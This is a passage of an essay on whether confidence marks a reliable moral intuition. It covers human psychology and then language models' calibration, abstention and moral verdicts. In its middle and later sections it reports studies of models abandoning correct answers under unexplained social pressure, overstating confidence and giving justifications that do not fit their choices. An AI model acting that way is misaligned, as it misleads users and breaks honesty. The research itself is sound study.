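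Cecchini also considers whether evolution would have made people's confidence reliable, since misplaced confidence leads to bad decisions. But evolution may sometimes favour overconfidence, because an animal that overrates itself will claim food and territory that a more realistic one would give up. Even if evolution had made people good at judging their chances in a fight, it is unclear why that skill would extend to judging whether promises to the dead are binding.

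A further problem is that people who lack a skill often lack what they would need to notice its absence, which psychologists call the *Dunning-Kruger effect*. Cecchini observes that if the effect holds for moral judgment, confidence can't make up for the unreliable content of an intuition, since the people with the worst intuitions would also be the worst at knowing when to doubt them. Nobody has established that it does, and showing it would again require knowing which moral judgments are bad. Still, the competence reply gives a good reason to trust the confidence of competent people but offers the rest no way to discover that they aren't competent.

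### Emotion as a way of recognising wrongs

Another reply is to defend strong feeling. The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions are themselves a form of moral intuition, and that people need them to understand what matters morally. Kauppinen also takes moral intuitions to be emotions, and James Hutton argues that people can gain moral knowledge through emotional experience. On views like these, someone who sees a child being humiliated recognises the wrong by feeling indignant, rather than by making a neutral judgment to which the feeling is added. Asking them to put the indignation aside and judge calmly could therefore make the wrong harder for them to recognise.

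Some evidence suggests that people make worse moral judgments without emotion. James Blair found that people with psychopathy, who feel little guilt or concern for others, tended not to distinguish between moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, and breaches of convention, such as wearing odd socks. Cecchini, who describes this work, notes that more recent evidence has challenged it. Even if Blair was right, his findings suggest only that having moral emotions helps. They would support relying on confidence only if stronger emotions also accompanied more accurate judgments.

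In some cases, the strength of a feeling plainly doesn't match what is morally at stake. Most people feel a great deal about one death but hardly any more about 1,000 deaths than about 800, although 200 further deaths are a very serious matter. Studies of giving have found that compassion can fade as the number of people in need grows. Disgust, by contrast, tends to overreact. It probably evolved to protect people from parasites and poison, where a false alarm means only a missed meal, and so it reacts to many things that are harmless but unfamiliar. A man from a segregated town may feel real revulsion when he sees a mixed couple. If he takes the strength of his revulsion as a sign that he is seeing a moral fact clearly, he will become more certain of something false.

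Hutton accepts that emotions are often mistaken, but replies that people can often notice when an emotion does not fit its object. This is surely true of everyday cases. A woman who is furious with a colleague for ignoring her in the corridor learns that he had just had bad news from his doctor, and her anger no longer seems to fit. If she corrects enough of her emotions in this way, the judgments she keeps may be fairly reliable, but that reliability would come from the checking. Before she learned about the doctor, she could not have told from the strength of her anger that she had misjudged her colleague.

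## What confidence is in a language model and how it is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give moral verdicts, and will state a level of confidence if asked. Factual questions are a sensible place to start examining that confidence, because researchers can check the answers.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. If it always picks the most probable token, it will normally give the same answer to a question each time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, which researchers call sampling, it can give different answers to the same question.

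Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. They then train it to be a useful assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. Many recent models, called reasoning models, also write out their working before they answer.

### One question, three measures

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hard factual question: who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? The options are (1) Linus Pauling, (2) Michael Sugeno, (3) Kazuo Tanaka and (4) Golden Gate. The correct answer is the second. The figures in the next three paragraphs are invented.

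To measure token probability, a researcher asks the model to reply with only the number of an option, then reads the probability the model gives to each number as the next token. If the model gives 4 per cent to "1", 58 to "2", 36 to "3" and 2 to "4", its answer is "2", with a token probability of 58 per cent.

The researcher can also ask the question 20 times, letting the model write a few sentences of reasoning each time, and count how often it reaches the same answer. If it chooses Sugeno 17 times, the rate of repetition is 85 per cent. If it had sampled a single token with no reasoning, it would have chosen Sugeno about 58 per cent of the time. The rate may be higher with reasoning because the model brings up something about Sugeno's work that leads most of the attempts to the same answer.

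To measure verbal confidence, the researcher shows the model the question and its answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be right on a scale from 0 to 100. The model replies with a number, such as "95".

So the model is 58, 85 or 95 per cent confident, depending on the measure. Each measure also has a weakness. Without numbered options, token probability depends on wording, because a model may split its probability between "Sugeno" and "Professor Sugeno". It can also mislead after a model has written out its reasoning. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to test token probability against correct answers in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but realised that a model that has just written "therefore the answer should be C" will give "C" a very high probability, however doubtful the reasoning was.

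Repeating the same answer is a kind of stability, and a stable answer can be wrong, in models as in people. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may give that answer 20 times out of 20.

Verbal confidence is the hardest to interpret. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the stated number is only generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. However, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's ratings of the same answers on two occasions had a correlation of 0.63, while token probabilities explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in its ratings, so the model was evidently drawing on something else that was fairly consistent. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4 between verbal confidence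 and token probability in four models.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

> ECE = sum over all bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share right in band − average confidence in band|

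Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 60–79% | 40 | 70% | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. Zero would be perfect.

A low ECE doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example, Ruth's ECE is zero, although her confidence was the same for every answer. Tom was 99 per cent sure of his seven right answers and 90 per cent sure of his three wrong ones. His confidence did separate them, but his ECE is 27.7 points (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 90) if each confidence level has its own band. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about models.

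In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models attempted proofs for 398 research-level challenges in theoretical computer science and stated how confident they were in each proof. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of only about 2 points on a measure closely related to ECE. But a separate checker accepted only about 2 per cent of its proofs, so a model that gave every proof 2 per cent confidence would have scored just as well.

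Researchers measure discrimination, the ability Tom has, with a score called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ruth scores 0.5, the same as chance, and Tom scores 1. This score is more relevant for anyone who wants to give confident answers more weight than hesitant ones.

### How well confidence predicts correct answers

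Language models' stated confidence is usually higher than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88 per cent and their accuracy was 79 per cent.

People are overconfident too, especially on hard questions, though they are often underconfident on easy ones. To see whether models share this pattern, the researchers told them a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die and estimate the chance that the guess was close enough. The researchers took the true chances from American life tables. When a guess had to be within one year, the models estimated a 34 per cent chance of success, but the true chance was about 10 per cent. When it had to be within 20 years, they estimated 80.5 per cent, but the true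 chance was 92 per cent. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by too little. The reasoning models did much better than the others, with an average correlation between estimated and true chances of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others.

Models' confidence may respond even less to difficulty than people's does. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with people in an earlier psychological study, and found that the models' confidence changed less as questions got harder. The comparison is rough because the people had answered different questions. The models also stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert than when told to answer as a layman, but were about equally accurate. This suggests that verbal confidence partly imitates how a certain kind of person talks.

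ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models and one human volunteer the same 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. The volunteer had an ECE of 5.3 points, better than any of the models, though one person can't stand for humanity. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came close, at about 7 points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34, worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models.

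Some results are more encouraging. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. More than 90 per cent of the models' most confident answers were right, and accuracy fell steadily as the models reported more uncertainty. The exams are public, so some of the questions may have been in the models' training data.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested more recent models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it was at least 90 per cent confident in all 123 answers and its confidence averaged 98.5 per cent, but only 83 per cent of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was at least 90 per cent confident in 97 answers and got 95 per cent of those right. It was 80 to 89 per cent confident in another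 20 and got 65 per cent of those right, so its lower ratings were a useful warning. These samples are small. A later audit also found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and its accuracy may be smaller.

At the other extreme, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a small model that runs on the user's device. The model's stated confidence in its answers to factual questions averaged 98.8 per cent, but its AUROC was 0.47, so its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

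It is less clear which of the three measures is best. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared two of them in four models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. Token probability had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and verbal confidence between 0.51 and 0.68. In reasoning models, verbal confidence did better in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because the probability of the final token doesn't reflect most of the uncertainty in the reasoning.

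The study by Xu and colleagues includes versions of all three measures. The table gives the ECE of Llama-3-70B, in points, for one of its easiest subjects and one of its hardest.

| Measure | High-school biology | Expert-level physics |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Three repeated answers, combined with stated confidence | 10.0 | 56.4 |
| Verbal confidence | 2.1 | 47.0 |

The model got about 90 per cent of the biology questions right and a little over a third of the physics questions. Verbal confidence was the best calibrated measure in biology but was much worse calibrated than token probability in physics. The middle row is a poor test of repetition because it also includes the model's stated confidence.

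*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies also disagreed about which measure of confidence is best. One found verbal confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probability better on less common questions, and a third found agreement among repeated answers better than verbal confidence. The paper adds that the best measure can depend on how the measures are compared, even when the answers stay the same. Anyone who reports that a model is "90 per cent confident" should therefore say how they measured it.

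### Whether models act on their confidence

People are usually willing to give an answer they are sure of, and Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence has the same effect on language models. They recorded the confidence of GPT-4o and three other models on 1,000 four-option questions, then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57 per cent of the time. Its confidence, measured as token probability and rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions, was a far better predictor of abstention than the difficulty of the question. At a confidence of about 77 per cent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

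To test whether confidence was the cause, the researchers turned to another model, Gemma 3 27B, and found a pattern in its internal activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. They then strengthened or weakened the pattern while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time when they weakened the pattern most and 7 per cent when they strengthened it most. Like the brain implant that Stratton-Lake imagined, strengthening the pattern increased confidence without adding knowledge. The model answered far more questions, and the share of its answers that were right fell from 59 to 54 per cent.

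Acting sensibly also means being more careful when mistakes are costly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is *c* can expect *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points from answering, so it should answer only if:

> *c* ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

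With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is at least 50 per cent confident. The threshold rises to about 91 per cent with a penalty of 10 and about 99 per cent with a penalty of 100. The researchers tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of questions. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

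Wang and colleagues then applied the rule for the models, using each model's stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more on a very hard exam, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for penalty size, from −0.54 to −0.09. So its stated confidence contained useful information that its decisions did not reflect. But even with the rule, none of the ten models reached zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because they were so often confident and wrong.

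The two studies are compatible, because confidence can determine which questions a model skips even if the model doesn't become more careful as the stakes rise. The instructions also differed. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Newer models differ in how readily they abstain from answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in one test of factual recall but fifteenth at declining to answer when it would otherwise have been wrong.

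In the later study, Kumaran asked whether verbal confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, and only then learned that they could either commit to an answer or withdraw it. Their ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Ratings that did estimate correctness could show the same gap if models withdrew every answer they rated below some cut-off, so Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that it shared with token probability. In the four models that answered without reasoning, what remained still predicted whether they would stand by an answer (a typical AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49), which makes verbal confidence look rather like firmness.

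### Training on human approval

In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people are shown pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer in each. Developers use these choices to train a second program to predict which answers people will like, then train the language model to produce answers that score well with it. If people prefer assured answers to hesitant ones, the model can score better by sounding sure, without being right more often. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason models overstate their confidence.

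The training can affect token probabilities as well. While a model is learning to predict text, it does best by assigning a probability of 60 per cent to an answer that appears 60 per cent of the time. When it is rewarded for its answers, it does best by always giving the one with the highest expected reward, which pushes that answer's probability towards 100 per cent. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback distorts models' internal probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an earlier finding that, in models trained this way, verbal confidence can be better calibrated than token probability, though verbal confidence is still too high.

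*Position* (2026) cites two studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. This evidence concerns reinforcement learning in general, which can reward correct answers rather than popular ones. If training penalizes a wrong answer no more than an admission of ignorance, a model that guesses will earn at least as much reward as one that admits it doesn't know.

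Anthropic still uses people's preferences to improve its models, according to its September 2026 system card. But this doesn't show that preference training made Mythos 5.1 abstain less often, since the company also changed other things between versions. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after preference training. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 covered only the finished models.

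Training could also make verbal confidence more accurate. Developers can reward a model with a score such as the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is right 70 per cent of the time does best on this score by saying "70 per cent". A model's internal activity often contains information about whether its answer is right, which such training could use. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes tests in which a simple classifier could partly separate right answers from wrong ones by reading this activity, even though the model's stated confidence in the same answers was almost useless.

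## Whether a language model's confidence can mark a moral intuition

Ethics has no answer key, so researchers who test a model's moral verdicts have to choose a stand-in for the right answers, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Moral answers under pressure

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models abandon their answers under social pressure. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection of short moral problems with answers. Kim and Flanigan counted those answers as right but said they don't regard them as objective moral truth.

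They then asked each question again, preceded by a note claiming that either experts or most respondents favoured one of the options. The strongest expert note said that "award-winning authorities and leading experts" had declared that option the only correct one. No note gave a reason. Kim and Flanigan measured how often a misleading note made a model abandon a right answer, and how often a helpful note made it correct a wrong one. The table gives averages for the strongest notes.

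| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Right answers abandoned after a misleading note | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | 40.2% | 36.8% |

The models moved towards the right answer more readily than away from it on factual questions, but moved about equally in both directions on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

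The first row of the table suggests a more mundane explanation. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the ETHICS answers about as often as chance would predict. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, sorting them into right and wrong amounts to sorting them at random, and answers in both groups should change at the same rate however the model responds to pressure. GPT-4o's score of only 48.6 per cent is also odd, given that a quarter of the questions concerned commonsense morality. The official answers, or the conversion of the problems to two options, may partly explain the low score.

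The models gave up about 37 per cent of their moral answers on somebody's say-so. This result doesn't depend on the official answers, because both kinds of note contradicted the model's first answer. The models differed widely. GPT-4o gave up 13 per cent of its right answers and GPT-4o-mini 68 per cent. None of the nine was a leading model by 2026.

For seven of the models, Kim and Flanigan could also read the token probability of the first answer. They sorted the correct answers by this probability and counted how many the models changed in response to a strong misleading note.

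| Token probability of the first answer | Factual answers that gave way | Moral answers that gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 50–70% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 70–90% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 90% | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Factual answers given with high confidence were much more stable than those given with low confidence, but among moral answers, the least confident were the most stable. If this is right, a high token probability is a poor sign that a model will keep the same moral verdict.

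Kim and Flanigan rightly call this comparison exploratory. Their model-by-model comparison of the most confident answers covered only six models, and the gap between moral and factual answers could have been due to chance. They also pooled answers from very different models. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest, gave up only 11.5 per cent of its moral answers. If it supplied most of the low-confidence answers, the first row may show how that one model behaves and little about confidence.

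When Kim and Flanigan asked the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the share of correct moral answers that the models changed under pressure rose from 37 to 51 per cent. They examined 250 cases in which a model had reasoned first and then changed its answer to a moral question under pressure, and found that the pressure had affected the reasoning itself in about four-fifths of them. After one model was told that most people chose a certain answer, its reasoning included the claim that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted and so morally acceptable.

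### Rewording, retelling and repetition

Scherrer and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure moral uncertainty in models by repeatedly asking the same questions in different forms. They found considerable uncertainty in ambiguous cases. Newer models are more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 of the same hard dilemmas, 60 times each, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. Most of the newer models clearly favored one option, usually the one that didn't break a moral rule.

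Recent models also answer consistently over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when researchers sent identical moral questions again days or weeks later, Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 per cent of the time. The rate for a third model, Luna, was 85.6 per cent, close to that of the people who judged six sacrificial dilemmas a week apart, though the questions were different.

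Small changes of wording rarely change language models' moral verdicts. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing the morally important phrases in clinical cases changed fewer than 9 per cent of decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, not clearly more than the 3 per cent that changed when the wording stayed the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five recent models each kept at least 90 per cent of their verdicts under paraphrase, whether or not they reasoned first, but it used only ten pairs of questions.

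In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked four models whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. Minor edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models answered the same version again. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3 per cent and made the models' explanations sound slightly more certain.

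In one story, a man asks his girlfriend whether she really wants caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. His actions were the same in both versions, so the new ending is a weak reason for a different verdict, though it might make a person like him less too.

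Running a dilemma repeatedly did help to predict which verdicts would change. When a model's answers hardly varied between runs, a given alteration to the story had a 15 to 25 per cent chance of changing its verdict. When they varied a lot, the chance was 35 to 55 per cent. Wright similarly found that people are less confident of the answers that shift.

A model's consistency gives only weak reassurance. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models, giving the same verdict in all three runs for 96 per cent of the dilemmas. Yet when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions, unchanged, from the user's message to the system message, which developers use to set up a model, GPT-4.1 changed 39 per cent of its verdicts on a sample of 100 stories.

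Developers can also train a model to be steadier without making it judge better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma in a set from classic novels. The model then judged the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the winners. After training, its answers contained "must" and "should" more often. The table compares the model before and after training.

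| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Took the narrator's side whichever party narrated | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive and half as easily swayed by the order of the options. But it was just as likely as before to tell both sides of a quarrel that they were right, and it was slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. The gain in stability didn't require training, since four worked examples at the start of the prompt cut the original model's reversals to 2.1 per cent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, and a fable can have more than one reasonable moral. Still, their experiment changed a model's decisiveness and checked what else changed, which nobody has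 managed with human moral judgment.

### What firmness would be in a model

Suppose a user tells a model that Hannah promised her dying father never to sell his violin, and the model replies that she should keep it. Audi would call this verdict an intuition only if it were non-inferential, firm, based on adequate understanding and independent of theory.

A reasoning model that first writes "promises still bind after a death" and then draws its conclusion seems to have inferred the verdict. A model that answers immediately writes down no premises, although its internal processing may contain something like them. Independence from theory is harder to assess, because models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy. But Audi objects only to relying on a theory, so the question, as with the utilitarian lecturer, is whether the verdict would be the same without the theory. Developers could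 in principle find out by training a second copy of the model without the utilitarian texts.

Firmness could mean at least three things in a model, and they come apart.

High token probability is the easiest sign of confidence to measure, but it describes how likely the model is to begin its answer in a certain way. Kim and Flanigan's figures suggest, though weakly, that this has little to do with whether the model will stand by a moral answer.

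**Repetition** is closer to what people mean by holding a view. A model starts each conversation afresh, so the only sense in which it can have settled a question is that it would settle it the same way again. But the rate of repetition depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain the effect. The model gives each possible token *k* a score *x*, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

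> probability of token *k* = e^(*x*ₖ ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of e^(*x* ÷ *T*) over all tokens

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model has a 70 per cent chance of replying "keep" and a 30 per cent chance of replying "sell". At 0.4, the temperature van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the chance of "keep" is about 89 per cent. At 0.2 it is about 99 per cent. A user can therefore make the model look nearly unanimous by lowering the temperature, without changing anything it has learned about promises. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, since developers typically use it in training. They add that even at that temperature, nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reveal how confident it is.

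Resistance to pressure comes closest to Audi's own test, that only something weighty should dislodge an intuition. An unexplained note in favour of the other option doesn't look weighty, but some of the notes reported a near-unanimous consensus, and Sidgwick would say that the dissent of equally good judges is a reason for doubt. Stubbornness also doesn't count as firmness in Audi's sense. When Kim and Flanigan told the models to judge independently of outside opinion, the share of right moral answers that the models abandoned fell from 37 to 16 per cent, but the share of wrong ones that they corrected fell just as far. A proper test would check whether a model resists empty pressure but yields to good reasons.

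Models respond to some considerations that people find important. Sauter and Schirmer changed their dilemmas, for example by making the hostages the decision-maker's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break a moral rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were very decisive about the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

Another problem affects all three measures, because firmness means having settled on an answer and most of these experiments made the model choose. People who must choose will do so whether or not they have made up their minds. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models could hand a decision over to someone else, and they did so in between 68 and 100 per cent of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models hardly ever said they were undecided between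 two patients when given that option, though people often did. How settled a model appears therefore depends on what it may do instead of answering.

### Seemings and understanding

Some definitions of intuition would be easier for a model to meet than Audi's. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, define moral intuitions as automatic moral judgments that a person experiences with substantial confidence. They wanted to identify the human judgments that should guide AI, and did not suggest that AI has intuitions. But a model that condemns cat torture instantly and with near certainty meets every part of their definition except, perhaps, the requirement that the judgment be experienced.

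Functionalists hold that a state counts as mental because of what produces it and what it does, so silicon could in principle have the same beliefs as a brain. On this view, a model has a moral intuition if considering a case puts it into a state that inclines it towards a verdict without inference, and that keeps doing so despite contrary arguments.

Some evidence suggests that models contain states of roughly the kind that could count as moral intuitions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, one for each of six areas of moral concern, such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The classifiers found patterns that were distinct but related, and more closely related than the patterns for comparable non-moral concepts. When a dilemma set two concerns against each other, its pattern was partly a combination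 of the patterns for those concerns. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models separate moral concepts much as people do.

Those dilemma patterns represented the conflict rather than a verdict on it. This is a little like the state of a utilitarian who approves of the push in the footbridge case but still feels that it is wrong. Researchers could look for a closer match by finding a pattern that favours condemning the push and checking whether it persists after the model reasons its way to approval, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after they are measured. If it did, a functionalist would have good grounds for calling the pattern a seeming.

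Many intuitionists would still disagree. If a seeming is a conscious state, no pattern of activity in a model amounts to one unless the model is conscious. Keeling and Street point out that one can be a functionalist about confidence without being one about conscious experience. On that view, a model could be confident that Hannah should keep the violin even if nothing seemed true to it. Stratton-Lake thinks intuitions are seemings, so for him such a model would have confidence but no intuition. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but find the current evidence inconclusive.

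The requirement of understanding raises a separate doubt. A model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding, which Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and their co-authors call the *facsimile problem* in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) gives an example. People rated it fairly good to pay off one's debts before buying things for oneself (2.56 on average) and slightly bad to pay them off before buying food for one's children (−0.32). GPT-4o-mini gave the two almost the same rating, 3.70 and 3.81. Its ratings barely varied when the researchers asked again, so it was extremely firm by the test of repetition, even though it had missed the moral importance of feeding the children.

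GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and the best models of 2026 may not make the same mistake. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that they now appear to show the moral perception that once seemed out of reach for machines, and invites sceptics to try their own dilemmas on one. A good conversation is some evidence of understanding, as it is with people, but models have read many more such conversations than any person has and could be imitating them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that some gave high-minded justifications that didn't fit their choices, as we would expect if they had learned the reasons and the verdicts separately.

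Unfamiliar cases are a better test, particularly pairs like the one about debts, in which changing a few words changes what matters. If a model passed enough of them, there would be strong reason to think it understood what it was judging, at least in the sense of knowing which features of a case its moral concepts apply to. It could then meet Audi's requirements, as far as behaviour can show. It would still be as hard to settle whether the model had a seeming as whether it was conscious.

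### Confidence and human agreement

A model's confidence could be evidence of moral truth even if the model has no intuitions, just as a thermometer's readings are evidence of temperature even though it has no beliefs. But testing a model's confidence, like testing a person's, requires an answer key, and we don't have one. Kim and Flanigan's official answers can't serve as one, since the models' answers matched them no more often than chance.

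A language model's confidence might still track how much people agree, because it learns from what they write. If nearly everything written about torturing cats condemns it, a model that predicts text well will give condemnation a very high probability. If writers are split over promises to the dead, its probabilities should be split too. On Koriat's account, people's own confidence also tracks agreement, since they are usually surest of the answers that most others share.

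Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this hypothesis in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 51,776 human verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, reworded the dilemmas so that models wouldn't recognise them, and asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then compared how often people and the model judged the behaviour acceptable.

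Where at least nine people in ten agreed, the models' answers were divided in much the same way as people's, which fits the hypothesis. Where people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' answers differed from people's by about 34 percentage points. If people split 50 to 50, a gap of that size means a model gave one answer about 84 per cent of the time. The models often settled on a single verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

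Sauter and Schirmer's results support the same conclusion. They asked 132 people about 20 of their dilemmas, and on 12 of them at least 30 per cent chose the minority answer. The GPT models and the newer Claude models were that divided on four at most. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, came closer to matching how people divided. Some small models were as divided as people overall, but on different dilemmas, so their divided answers look more like noise.

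The hypothesis therefore seems to hold in only one direction. Models are usually consistent when people agree, but a model's consistency is a poor sign that people agree. Suppose that people agree about 50 of 100 dilemmas and are split over the rest, and that a model gives a nearly unanimous verdict on all of the first 50 and on 35 of the others. Of its 85 confident verdicts, only 50 (59 per cent) are on dilemmas where people agree, hardly more than the 50 per cent expected from picking dilemmas at random. The model's hesitation is far more informative, since all 15 of its hesitant verdicts are on dilemmas where people are split.

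Training on human approval may be part of the explanation, since it can turn a modest majority in the training text into near unanimity in the model's answers. Sauter and Schirmer suggest this too, but neither they nor Russo and colleagues compared the same model before and after such training.

Even if a model's confidence followed human agreement perfectly, it would not be enough to mark a moral intuition as genuine. A model trained only on the sermons, letters and newspapers of the segregated town would condemn mixed marriages with great confidence. Real models learn from far more varied sources, which gives them some protection against one town's prejudices but does not protect them against a mistake that most writers share.

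### The same question a thousand times

Models allow experiments that can't be done with people. Someone who judges the footbridge case twice may remember the first answer, but a model without access to its earlier conversations can't. A researcher can present the case to it 1,000 times in an afternoon, and if 700 of its answers are that the push is wrong, the true rate of that answer is very probably within three percentage points of 70%. The researcher can then put the switch case first in another 1,000 conversations to measure the effect of order, without worrying about practice or boredom.

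In language models, researchers can also manipulate causes that they can only observe in people. They can strengthen an internal pattern linked to confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did with factual questions, and see whether the model becomes less likely to change a moral verdict. They could also train two copies of a model on the same text, except that a certain moral claim appears thousands of times more often in one copy's text, with no further argument for it. If that copy became more confident in the claim, repetition alone would have produced the added confidence. Sidgwick suspected that familiar opinions can seem certain for this reason, and the experiments on people have not isolated the effect. The result would be about models, however, and only suggestive about people's moral intuitions.

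A thousand answers from one model all come from the same training, so they don't count as the opinions of a thousand judges. If that training introduced an error, collecting more answers won't correct it.

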